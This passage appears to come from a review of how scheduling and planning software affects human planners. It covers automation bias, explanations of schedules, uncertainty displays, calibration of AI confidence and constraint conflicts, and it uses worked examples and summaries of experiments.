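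Suppose a system proposes 200 schedules a year, 20 of them flawed. A practised planner who finds half of the flaws catches ten a year. If the planner later finds only one in five, they catch four. The software then seems to the planner to have improved, although it still produces 20 flawed schedules a year. Trust could rise as a result, unless someone traces the extra late orders back to the schedules.

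A rusty planner also has less reason to check. Under the earlier rule, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 250 euros when the planner is practised, but only 0.1 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 100 euros when the planner is rusty. If a check costs 150 euros, the rusty planner is right to skip it, and then loses more practice. The planner's self-confidence may also fall, which by Lee and Moray's rule would increase reliance even if trust stayed the same.

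This could plausibly happen in a factory, but the experiments on trust are too short to test it. The dairy experiment with two faults lasted three days. The signallers had used ARS for years, but Balfe and colleagues did not test how well they could work without it.

Planners may also keep more of their skill than the example assumes. The chemical planners that Larco and colleagues observed rarely built a new schedule, but they regularly repaired existing ones. Much of what a planner needs to know to check a schedule, such as which supplier is in trouble, comes from phone calls rather than from working out sequences. The risk may be greater for new planners, who could spend their careers approving schedules without ever building one.

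### Recording what senior planners know

Scheduling software can also preserve knowledge. If only two senior planners know that a certain machine can't hold a tight tolerance, the plant may lose that knowledge when they retire, with or without a scheduling system. If they enter it as a constraint, the solver will apply it to every later schedule, and new planners will benefit from it from their first day.

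An algorithm can also learn from experts' choices without anyone writing down the rules, as one did in Gombolay and colleagues' maternity-ward experiment. Other doctors and nurses accepted most of its good suggestions. This evidence comes from scheduling, though in a simulated hospital.

As McKay found, some of what planners know can't easily or legally go into a program, and what does go in can become outdated. If a plant overhauls a machine, an old constraint may keep suitable jobs off it for years because nobody remembers why the constraint was added. Senior planners should record the reason for each constraint so that their successors can tell when to remove it.

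## Do explanations help planners catch a bad schedule?

Few planners have time to check every job in a proposed schedule, so researchers have developed software that explains schedules to them. An explanation might please planners, make them more willing to accept the schedule, or help them notice that it is bad, but it doesn't always do all three. If planners accept more schedules because they like the explanations, the plant is worse off when those extra schedules are flawed. Studies of scheduling have mostly measured what people like. The experiments on catching errors used other tasks, and their results are mixed.

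### What software can explain

A scheduling system can explain why a schedule is feasible, why it didn't propose a different one, and what effect a change would have. In the earlier example of three jobs on one machine, the system proposes the order B, A, C because it has no record that B's material will arrive two hours late. If a planner asks why this order is feasible, the answer is that the machine is free and nothing in the records stops B from starting at hour 0. If the planner asks why the order isn't A, C, B, the answer is that B would be four hours late. If the planner asks what would happen if the order were A, B, C, the answer is that no job would be late.

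All these answers are correct according to the system's records. The answer about cost would help a planner who has heard about the delivery, because it shows that running A first is safe. A planner who hasn't heard would probably just feel reassured. An explanation computed from the records can't reveal a constraint that is missing from them. At best it shows what the system assumed, such as B's start at hour 0, and the planner may then ask about the material.

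Some earlier methods had to solve the whole problem again to answer a "why not" question. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a faster method, which builds a graph of the reasons behind a solution and has a language model put them into words. On hard project-scheduling problems, it computes explanations in much less time than a solver needs to find a solution. This speed matters to planners who reschedule several times a day. The researchers have planned a study of whether people find the explanations useful, but have not yet run it.

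### Moving one job or swapping two

*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to explain whether a schedule could be shorter. It covers a simple problem in which several workers or identical machines share a set of independent jobs, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. A schedule is feasible if each job is assigned to exactly one worker. Proving that a schedule is the best possible can take impractically long, so the software checks only whether moving one job or swapping two would shorten it.

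Both tests start with the worker who finishes last. Suppose this worker finishes at hour C and another worker at hour D. Moving a job of p hours from the first worker to the second shortens the longer of their two days if

C − D > p.

Swapping it for a shorter job of q hours does so if

C − D > p − q.

In both cases, the gap between the two workers has to be larger than the amount of work that changes hands.

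Suppose one worker has jobs of 5 and 4 hours, and another has a job of 3 hours. They finish at hours 9 and 3, a gap of 6 hours. The 4-hour job is shorter than the gap, so moving it to the second worker cuts the makespan from 9 hours to 7. The software flags the schedule and names the job to move. No other schedule would take less than 7 hours, so in this case following the explanation gives the best schedule.

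Now suppose one worker has two 9-hour jobs, and the other has jobs of 4, 4, 3 and 3 hours:

| Change | Finishing times | Makespan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 and 14 | 18 |
| Move a 9-hour job | 9 and 23 | 23 |
| Swap a 9-hour job for a 4-hour job | 13 and 19 | 19 |
| Swap a 9-hour job for a 3-hour job | 12 and 20 | 20 |
| Swap a 9-hour job for a 4-hour and a 3-hour job | 16 and 16 | 16 |

The schedule passes because no single move or swap would shorten it. The software can truthfully give this explanation and the planner may still accept a poor schedule, since giving each worker jobs of 9, 4 and 3 hours would save two hours. Čyras and colleagues say that passing the tests doesn't prove a schedule is optimal, but they call a schedule that passes "efficient", which a planner could easily take to mean the best available.

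With two workers, a schedule that passes is at most a third longer than the best one. If the worker who finishes last has only one job, no schedule can be shorter. Otherwise, that worker's shortest job takes at most half of the makespan. Moving it to the other worker wouldn't shorten the schedule, so the other worker must also be busy for at least half of the makespan. The total work is then at least one and a half times the makespan, and even a perfect split would take at least three quarters of the makespan. This guarantee is useful, but when the best schedule takes 18 hours, it still allows one that takes 24.

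The tests can also flag an optimal schedule when there are three or more workers. Suppose one worker has a 6-hour job, another has two 3-hour jobs, and a third has a 1-hour job. The first two finish at hour 6 and the third at hour 1. Because of this 5-hour gap, the software would flag the schedule and suggest moving a 3-hour job to the third worker, but the makespan would still be 6 hours because of the 6-hour job. Čyras and colleagues state that every optimal schedule passes both tests, but this one doesn't. The mistake arises only when several workers tie for the latest finish, and recalculating the makespan before showing the explanation would easily fix it.

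The software produces explanations by treating each possible pairing of a job and a worker as an argument and linking arguments that conflict, such as two workers doing the same job. It then finds the link responsible for a problem and fills in a sentence, for example that swapping two named jobs would improve the schedule. Planners can rule out a pairing because a nurse is ill, or require one because a nurse has volunteered, and the software flags any schedule that violates these requirements. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of jobs times the square of the number of workers. For 60 jobs and 10 workers, that is on the order of 360,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

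### Testing the method at Terranova

In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025), Leigh, Letsios and colleagues extended the method to workers who travel between jobs, adding distance, the order of each worker's jobs, skills, and instruments such as vans and toolkits. They built a tool with Terranova, an Italian utility software company, and tested it on 28 Terranova employees.

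Each employee answered one set of questions by hand and another with the tool. In most questions, they had to improve a schedule that was infeasible or longer than necessary. In one, a worker had a single job while another had three, and a correct answer was to move a particular job to the first worker. The tool drew charts of travel and working time and listed changes to choose from. The researchers randomly assigned employees to four groups, which differed in the set of questions they answered with the tool and in whether they switched between the two methods from question to question.

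People answered 54% of questions correctly by hand and 74% with the tool. The median time per question was 368 seconds by hand and 71 seconds with the tool. The difference in accuracy is statistically clear if the 608 answers are treated as independent, but they came from only 28 people. Only half of one group reached the end. The average session took 2 hours and 23 minutes.

The time saving is probably real, since adding up routes by hand is slow. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the researchers largely used the tool's own checks to mark the answers. A schedule counted as correct if it passed the tests for feasibility and efficiency, so the 18-hour schedule above would count as correct. People with the tool could also see its suggestions before submitting an answer.

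On one question, the tool recommended a schedule that was not optimal, and every respondent gave a makespan that was optimal by the tool's standard. This is consistent with over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether anyone looked for a better schedule. Leigh and colleagues report that, on some questions, people working by hand found better solutions than the tool found immediately.

The tool did worst when its tests didn't cover the change that was needed. In one question, a job needed two instruments that different workers held. Moving the job couldn't help, but the tool kept suggesting moves in a loop. The solution was to move one of the instruments, and only 29% of respondents got the schedule right. A planner could have the same trouble when the solution is to borrow a machine or change a delivery date, which a test of job moves doesn't cover.

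The study can't show whether the explanations helped, because no group had the tool without them. The improvement could have come from the charts, the automatic calculations or the list of suggestions. Comparing the tool with and without its explanations would settle this. In most questions, people also already knew that the schedule needed improving, whereas a planner first has to notice that something is wrong. In the question closest to a planner's usual decision, people had to choose the best of three schedules, and those with the tool did worse than those without it. That is only one question, and the researchers suspect that downloading and comparing several schedules confused people.

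### What planners ask for

For *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions for smart production* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the University of Augsburg gave a questionnaire to all 11 planners on a team that schedules German plants for a multinational manufacturer. The team's current software is simple, and the planners have to adjust its schedules by hand every day. The questions covered repairing a schedule when a delivery doesn't arrive and planning the order of jobs for the coming days.

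Six planners said they wouldn't trust a repaired schedule without further information, and eight said so of the daily plan. They could choose several kinds of information about a proposed schedule:

| Information about the schedule | Planners who wanted it |
| --- | --- |
| Why a schedule that may break a constraint is still worth choosing | 8 of 11 |
| The constraints | 5 of 11 |
| Assumptions the developers made about the problem | 4 of 11 |

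A list of assumptions is the most likely of these explanations to expose a missing constraint, but the fewest planners asked for it. Heider and colleagues warn that the system's assumptions may sometimes be wrong because the company's databases are incomplete. The explanations planners want may therefore be quite different from those that would help them catch errors.

The planners also gave conflicting answers about how much detail they wanted. Eight asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, but nine wanted information about the search to fit into a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something on screen. A short note seems the safer choice, given Cegarra and Hoc's finding that people performed poorly when they tried to follow the algorithm. It could include when the software found its schedule, which ten of the 11 planners wanted to know, either always or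 when it happened close to the end of the search, because more computing time might then produce a better schedule.

Planners at the company had said that without explanations they would recheck every proposed schedule or ignore the proposals. Explanations could save them a lot of time, but they could also replace checks that would have caught a flaw. For repairs, all 11 said that good ratings would be enough if the system described the schedule and explained the ratings. In the three-job example, B, A, C would get a perfect rating for lateness and the system could explain exactly why, so the planner would have less reason to phone the supplier.

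Other studies have measured whether people like explanations of schedules. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022), which concerns staff scheduling at the bank J.P. Morgan, people liked automatic explanations more than human-written ones when a schedule didn't meet an employee's preference. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people preferred shorter explanations of a meeting schedule. These results could help a designer write explanations that planners will read, but a bad schedule can also come with a short, pleasant explanation.

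### A scheduling rule that planners can read

Software can also follow a rule simple enough for planners to read. *An intelligent Digital Twin based on machine learning for interpretable decision-making* (Genetti, Scarton and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach at Adige, an Italian manufacturer of machines that cut and bend tubes. The researchers built a digital twin, a computer model of the plant and part of its supply chain, and used it to test schedules. The first version of the software used several optimisation methods whose workings the planners couldn't see. It gave promising results in simulation, but the planners and the operations director were reluctant to trust it and kept asking why it proposed the schedules it did.

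The second version uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about each customer order. The questions cover the type of machine ordered, when two bought-in components will arrive, the delivery date and the number of orders left. The answers determine the order's priority, from 1 to 10, and a separate procedure starts work on the highest-priority orders as space, workers and components become available. A planner can see from the tree which facts affect an order's priority and which don't.

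Staff still found the abbreviations and some branches hard to follow, so the researchers had language models describe the tree in ordinary words. In individual meetings, five production experts all said the descriptions made the tree quicker and easier to understand. This is evidence that they liked the descriptions, but the researchers didn't test whether the experts understood the tree correctly or could spot a bad rule.

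A test would have been useful because the published descriptions disagree. Four language models described the same decision tree. In three of the descriptions, an order gets high priority if its delivery date is near and the first component arrives early. In the fourth, if the component arrived long ago, the priority then depends on the type of machine. Both accounts sound like plausible scheduling policies, but they can't both be right. The tree was also on the screen, so a careful reader could have checked the descriptions against it, but they were meant to spare people that effort.

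The researchers also let an expert vote for one of the two best trees at regular intervals while the software searched for better ones. With the votes, the software needed up to 21% fewer simulations to reach the same makespan, and the improvement was statistically clear on two of five datasets. The explanations may have helped the expert recognise good rules. But any vote, even a random one, made the software build more of its new trees from one of the two best trees, which could speed up the search by itself. A comparison with random votes would separate the two effects. Adige was still introducing the system when the paper appeared, so there were no figures yet on how planners use it.

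### Explanations that put people off

Explaining a method can make people less willing to follow its advice, even when the advice is good. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* after developing a spare-parts planning tool for an equipment manufacturer. The company chose to explain the tool's method because it expected this to make planners follow the recommendations more closely.

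In the main experiment, 509 people recruited online forecast demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecasts and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same advice. One group received no explanation, another learned that the algorithm took the average of the last ten periods, and a third learned that it was a neural network and saw how it calculated a forecast. The researchers measured how far people moved from their own forecast towards the algorithm's:

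| What people learned about the method | Movement towards the advice | Average error of final forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 49.3% | 111 units |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 135 units |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 107 units |

If someone first forecast 800 units and the algorithm forecast 1,000, these figures would put the final forecast at about 899, 873 or 911. The average was a very good method here because demand varied around a constant level. The algorithm's error was only 66 units, so everyone would have done better to follow it more closely. People gave its advice less weight if they considered the method too simple, but not if they considered it too complex. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues), explaining a simple but optimal method likewise improved people's understanding but worsened their forecasts.

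Simple scheduling rules could have the same problem. On a single machine with all jobs ready to start, running jobs in order of due date keeps the longest delay as short as possible. But a planner who learns that the software only sorts jobs by due date might override it because the method seems too crude. Telling planners when a simple rule is provably the best might help, though the experiment didn't test this.

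The experiment measured whether people accepted advice, and all the advice was good, so the results don't show that a company should hide a simple method or advertise a complex one. If the neural network had been wrong, its impressive description might have made people's forecasts worse. A planner who knows that a forecast is an average of the last ten periods can tell that it doesn't include an order a customer phoned in this morning. The forecasters in the experiment had no such private information, so they had no chance to benefit in this way from knowing how the method worked.

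### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

The closest evidence on catching errors comes from experiments in which students manage uninhabited vehicles. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the screen also showed which conditions, such as traffic, the aid had included in its calculations and how each one affected them. With this information, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and trusted the aid more.

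Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean people catch more errors. In two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, explanations helped people more with accepting correct advice than with rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. But the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes research in which people got better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

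How often people expect errors may explain some of this disagreement. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, students worked with a more or a less reliable aid. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but didn't stop them accepting wrong advice from the more reliable one. The students may not have examined the explanations closely when they expected the advice to be right. A factory would normally keep a scheduling system only if it was right most of the time, so its planners are more like the students with the more reliable aid.

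Recommendations may discourage people from reading explanations closely. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the same vehicle selection task with and without recommendations. The explanatory charts were sometimes wrong because the system had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. Students were worse at telling accurate charts from inaccurate ones when they also had a recommendation. But they chose vehicles faster and more accurately with recommendations, and the charts improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with them. It would therefore probably be a mistake to give planners charts without a proposed schedule.

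In these experiments, people could find a condition the system had missed by comparing two parts of the screen. The map showed all the conditions, and the most detailed chart showed those the system had counted. Factory planners often have to compare the screen with something they heard on the phone. This is easier if the software shows which inputs it used. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut their prediction errors by 25%.

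## Does showing how uncertain a schedule is help planners judge it?

A Gantt chart usually gives each job one start time and one finish time. If the software calculates these from average processing times, the chart doesn't show how much processing times vary, and the finish time it shows can be earlier than the average actual finish time.

Suppose two machines start at hour 0 and run one job each. Each job takes 8 or 12 hours with equal chance, independently of the other, and the order ships when both are done. The average job takes 10 hours, so a schedule built on averages shows completion at hour 10. But both jobs take 8 hours only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and otherwise the order has to wait until hour 12. The expected completion time is

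0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 12 = 11 hours,

and the chance of finishing by hour 10 is 25%.

With five such machines the chance falls to about 3%. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, warns of the same effect in large projects, where each extra path leading to a milestone lowers the chance of meeting it on time. Averages do less harm when one machine runs two such jobs in a row, because a short job can make up for a long one. The schedule then shows the correct average, 20 hours, and the chance of finishing by then is 75%.

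The expected completion time also depends on whether the delays have a common cause. If the only cause of delay is a hard batch of steel that slows both machines, either both jobs take 8 hours or both take 12. The expected completion is then hour 10, and the chance of finishing by hour 10 is 50%.

### Ranges, chances, flags and stress tests

| Display | What it might show for the two machines |
| --- | --- |
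| Completion range | The order finishes between hours 8 and 12 |
| Chance of meeting a due date | 25% by hour 10, 100% by hour 12 |
| Flag on doubtful data | The processing times come from only a few past runs |
| Stress test | About 750 of 1,000 simulated runs finish after hour 10 |

A range is easy to draw on a Gantt chart, but it doesn't show how likely each time is, for example that hour 12 is three times as likely as hour 8. Aigner, Miksch and colleagues (2005) tested PlanningLines, a way of drawing uncertain task times in project plans. People made fewer mistakes and worked faster with it than with a traditional chart. This is evidence that people can read such a display, which they need to do before they can use it to judge a plan.

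The chance of meeting a due date is more directly useful, because a planner who sees a 25% chance of finishing by hour 10 can promise the customer hour 12 instead.

A stress test draws a random duration for each job, works out when the schedule would finish, and repeats this many times. The result depends on which delays the test includes. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a test of the construction schedule for a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas. The project executive had listed 22 risks, and interviews with 14 experts added 11 more. GAO merged some, dropped others and simulated the remaining 20. A factory that tested only the risks its own planners thought of would probably miss some too.

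Uncertainty flags can point planners to a particular record. *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Explanations* (2023) gives a production example in which software predicts how long a task will take with each available worker. The prediction for the assigned worker is marked as highly uncertain, while the predictions for more experienced workers have medium uncertainty, so the user assigns a different worker.

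In the earlier three-job example, a stress test that varies only the processing times would miss the late material for job B, and so would a range or percentage based on that test. A flag showing that nobody has confirmed B's delivery would at least give the planner a reason to phone the supplier.

An interface can sometimes remove the uncertainty instead of displaying it. Azani and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Yahouni and colleagues (2018) that tested an interface showing live production status, disruptions and scheduling conflicts. The interface significantly improved scheduling decisions in highly uncertain situations.

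### Forecast bands for hospital shifts

The closest test of an uncertainty display in scheduling comes from a German hospital. For *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built a prototype that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent over the next 30 days. They developed it in several rounds with people who know the work. After a session with an experienced shift planner, for example, they grouped the hourly forecasts into early, late and night shifts.

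Sixteen hospital staff then each tried three versions of the forecast. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts, and four were nurses. The first version showed a single line. The second added a 95% band, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and a note on how to read it. The third also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

| | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past results |
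| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in decisions (out of 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Trust rating | 4.97 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Finding days that needed action (0 to 1) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding days with the most uncertain absences (0 to 1) | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The scores in the last two rows fall when people miss a day or name a wrong one. Adding the band clearly lowered people's confidence in their decisions, but trust didn't change significantly. The partial recovery in confidence with past results could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone saw that version last.

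People often misread the band. When asked which day was most uncertain, they tended to pick the day when the band was highest rather than widest, even after reading the note. Some who understood the band didn't see how to use it. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

The study can't show whether the bands helped anyone catch a bad forecast, because the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions and planted no wrong forecasts. The drop in confidence, which was unrelated to how well people answered the questions, might therefore have been sensible caution or needless doubt. People also rated their confidence only once per version, so the ratings can't show whether they became more doubtful about the uncertain days in particular.

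In a second task, the same people judged six suggested shift changes with and without short reasons. They accepted about 4.5 of the six either way, but with reasons they spent 65% of their viewing time on the shift plan itself, compared with 73% without them. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons took the place of checking.

Showing people how uncertain an automated answer is may lead them to check it less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with a language model's help. When the screen showed how uncertain each step of the model's reasoning was, people did fewer web searches and opened fewer source links. Marking uncertain words made them agree with the model more. Neither display reliably improved their accuracy. A planner who is shown in detail which jobs are doubtful might likewise make fewer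 phone calls, even though planners learn about late material through those calls.

### Colours or numbers

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing bands with colour-coded risk levels or written warnings, and linking these to actions such as adding staff. Colours are easier to read than bands, but they can hide or exaggerate differences.

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people match customer e-mails to prepared replies that an AI had ranked. Half saw a traffic light beside each reply and half saw a number. For two of the ten e-mails, the correct reply was in second place:

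| Scores of the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Correct with lights | Correct with numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 43 of 51 | 51 of 53 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 45 of 51 | 35 of 53 |

The red light probably discouraged people from choosing the correct reply, while two yellow lights left them to choose for themselves. There were only two such e-mails, so the difference could also come from the e-mails themselves. Everyone saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether either form was better than none. The results suggest that the cut-off between colours matters. If a factory's software marks a job red when its chance of being on time is below 50%, jobs at 49% and 51% will look very different, and jobs at 51% and 79% might look the same.

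### Following a forecast less

In *Should I Follow this Model?* (2021), Leffrang and Müller had 79 students forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead. The students made their own forecast, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise theirs. The algorithm's forecast appeared as a single line, a line with a 95% band, or a set of 20 possible lines.

The band made no clear difference to how closely people followed the algorithm. With the 20 lines, their final forecasts were about 45% further from the algorithm's than with a single line. Azani and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people accept suggestions less when they can see the uncertainty, but it found this only with the 20 lines.

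Following the algorithm less was probably a mistake in most cases, because its median error was 10.86, compared with 17.70 for the students' first forecasts. But the algorithm was sometimes badly wrong, and its average error was slightly larger than theirs. The 20 lines would have been valuable if they had led students to depart from the algorithm mainly when it was badly wrong, but the analysis didn't examine whether they did.

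In other experiments, by contrast, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were mostly more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, Leffrang and Müller (2025) repeated their comparison with 239 people and found a U-shaped relation between the display of uncertainty and forecasting performance. This time they stressed the benefits of uncertainty bands. Showing uncertainty can evidently raise or lower acceptance, depending on the display and the task.

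### When the stated confidence is wrong

The probability shown on a schedule can be wrong. Suppose a system calculates a 90% chance that an order will be on time but ignores the risk of material arriving late, which independently delays one order in five. The true chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI misstates its confidence. In each of two experiments, 126 people identified American cities from photographs, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and stated confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second experiment, people were also told whether the confidence was too low, accurate or too high, and got feedback during ten practice tasks.

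| Average stated confidence | Adoption of advice, no warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Adoption of advice, with warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, with warning and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

When the AI misstated its confidence, only about a quarter of people noticed without a warning, compared with about three quarters of those given a warning and feedback. Those who received the warning and feedback followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but rejected more of its good advice, so their accuracy hardly improved. They also lost trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as before.

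People can learn to correct for misstated confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers describe the correction with the formula

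log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c)).

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Someone with b = −1 and w = 1 would treat a stated 90% as about 77%.

In this experiment, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and people had no other information for judging its answers. When the researchers reversed the confidence, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. A planner who handles one schedule a day would need ten weeks to see 50 outcomes. Outcomes for individual jobs would come faster, but one breakdown can delay many jobs at once, so they would teach the planner less than the same number of independent outcomes.

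Experts can accept a wrong answer even when it comes with an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with a model's help and agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the experts had no warning about them. A schedule built without a necessary constraint would likewise be wrong but show low uncertainty.

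### Lower trust and better calibrated trust

Suppose half of a plant's schedules have a 95% chance of finishing on time and the other half have a 65% chance. The planner starts out expecting 90% for all of them. A new display could make the planner warier of every schedule, or help them tell the two kinds apart:

| Planner's estimates | Safer schedules | Riskier schedules | Average estimate | Average squared error |
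| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the display | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.170 |
| Warier of everything | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Tells them apart | 95% | 65% | 80% | 0.138 |

The squared error compares each estimate with the outcome, which is 1 if the schedule finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. A questionnaire about the system as a whole couldn't distinguish the two cases, because average trust falls by the same amount in both. Only the planner who can tell the schedules apart knows which to check first.

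An uncertain schedule isn't necessarily flawed, either. The two-machine schedule has only a 25% chance of finishing by hour 10, but rearranging two jobs on two identical machines wouldn't help. A planner who rejects the schedule wastes time and would do better to accept it and promise a later delivery.

### What a factory test would need to measure

A test should therefore include both flawed schedules and sound schedules with uncertain times. Some flaws should be in jobs the display marks as doubtful, and others in jobs it shows as safe, such as a job with a material delay that isn't recorded in the system. Researchers could then compare planners who see exact times with planners who see the display, counting missed flaws and needless changes separately for each kind of schedule. If the display helps planners catch marked flaws but makes them miss more unmarked ones, an overall score could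 hide the harm.

Researchers should ask planners, before they release each schedule, to estimate its chance of finishing on time and name the job most at risk. The estimates would show whether planners' trust matches the schedule's real quality, and the named jobs would show whether they can read the display. Researchers should also record calls to suppliers, promised delivery dates and the time spent on each schedule, because a planner may respond to uncertainty without moving any jobs.

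The display's probabilities also need testing. About 80% of the jobs it gives an 80% chance of being on time should be on time. Planners complicate this check when they act on the display. If a planner sees a 40% chance and borrows a machine so that the job finishes on time, the 40% will look too low. Researchers would have to simulate what would have happened without the borrowed machine.

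## Does it help to let planners choose, edit or approve the schedule?

A planner who suspects a flaw in a schedule can act on it only in the ways the software allows. Some systems let the planner approve or reject the whole schedule. Others let the planner edit it, rerun the solver with different goals and limits, or choose among several good schedules.

In the earlier three-job example, the system proposes the order B, A, C because it has no record that B's material arrives at hour 2:

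| What the planner can do | If the planner knows about the delivery | If the planner doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve or reject | Rejects B, A, C, but may get B, C, A next | Approves B, A, C |
| Edit the schedule | Moves A to the front | Sees nothing to fix |
| Change the limits and solve again | Enters hour 2 as B's earliest start and gets A, B, C | Sees no limit to change |
| Choose among several | Picks A, B, C | Sees three orders with no late jobs |

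Rejecting the schedule is the weakest option because it gives the solver no information about the problem. Editing fixes today's schedule, but the solver may put B first again at the next run. A corrected delivery time, by contrast, stays in the records. None of the options supplies the missing fact, but a list of alternatives might prompt the planner to ask a question, because it would show that B can run second without making any job late.

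### Three commitments that could not all hold

The most detailed account of giving planners these options is by DeJans (2026, *The Fifth Column*), who worked on a production planning system at a very large, unnamed manufacturer. The system decided how many of each product to make, where, when and with which suppliers, a level above sequencing jobs on machines. Before this system, dozens of planners each kept a spreadsheet, and a coordinator reconciled them by hand over several weeks. One supply planner spent 45 minutes satisfying a supplier's minimum order requirement that had expired two quarters earlier.

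The first version of the model took a few weeks to build and a minute or two to solve. The planners were willing to use it if it respected all the existing rules, but the rules contradicted each other. In one meeting, a planner said that the plant needed to make at least 600 units of a popular product, another that no product could exceed 40% of the plant's output, and a third that the plant could make at most 1,000 units in total. The last two limits together allow at most 400 units of any product. When the planners used spreadsheets, somebody would have quietly lowered a forecast. The solver reported that no plan was possible and listed the three conflicting rules.

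A simple way to find such a conflict is to remove the constraints one at a time. The solver puts a constraint back only if the rest have a solution without it. The constraints that remain form a minimal conflict, which means that they can't all hold, but dropping any one of them would leave a set that has a solution.

Suppose the model also has a labour limit of 1,200 units. If the solver removes this limit first, the other three constraints still conflict, so it leaves the labour limit out. Removing any of the other three makes a plan possible, so the solver puts each of them back. But if it removes the plant limit first, the labour limit still allows only 480 units of the product (40% of 1,200), so the solver leaves out the plant limit and reports the labour limit instead. The reported conflict can therefore depend on the order of removal, and fixing one conflict may reveal another.

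The company could resolve the original conflict by lowering the minimum to 400 units, raising the product's share to 60%, or expanding the plant to 1,500 units. The planner who had asked for 600 eventually said the number might be flexible if some customer orders could move to the following month. DeJans believes this was easier to say because the solver's output had shown the conflict without favoring any side.

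If nobody had entered the plant's capacity, the solver would have found no conflict and returned a plan for at least 1,500 units without any warning.

### Putting a price on a constraint

Planners still defended many of their constraints, often because they remembered a crisis that the constraint would have prevented. DeJans's team therefore let the solver break a constraint at a price. The solver maximises

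profit − p × s,

where s is the size of the violation and p is a penalty per unit that people choose. With several such constraints, the solver subtracts a penalty for each.

Suppose a contract requires a plant to buy 500 castings a month, but the plant needs only 300 and each surplus casting costs it 40 euros. Meeting the contract costs 200 × 40 = 8,000 euros. If the penalty p is 30 euros for each casting below the minimum, buying only 300 incurs a penalty of 6,000 euros, so the solver breaks the minimum. If p is 50 euros, the penalty is 10,000 euros and the solver keeps to the minimum. The planner learns more from the 8,000 euros than from p, because that figure is the cost of the constraint, while p only records how much somebody wanted to protect the constraint.

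One procurement manager learned that a minimum purchase volume was costing the company hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon. The company had negotiated the minimum three years earlier, when demand was different, and had never reviewed it.

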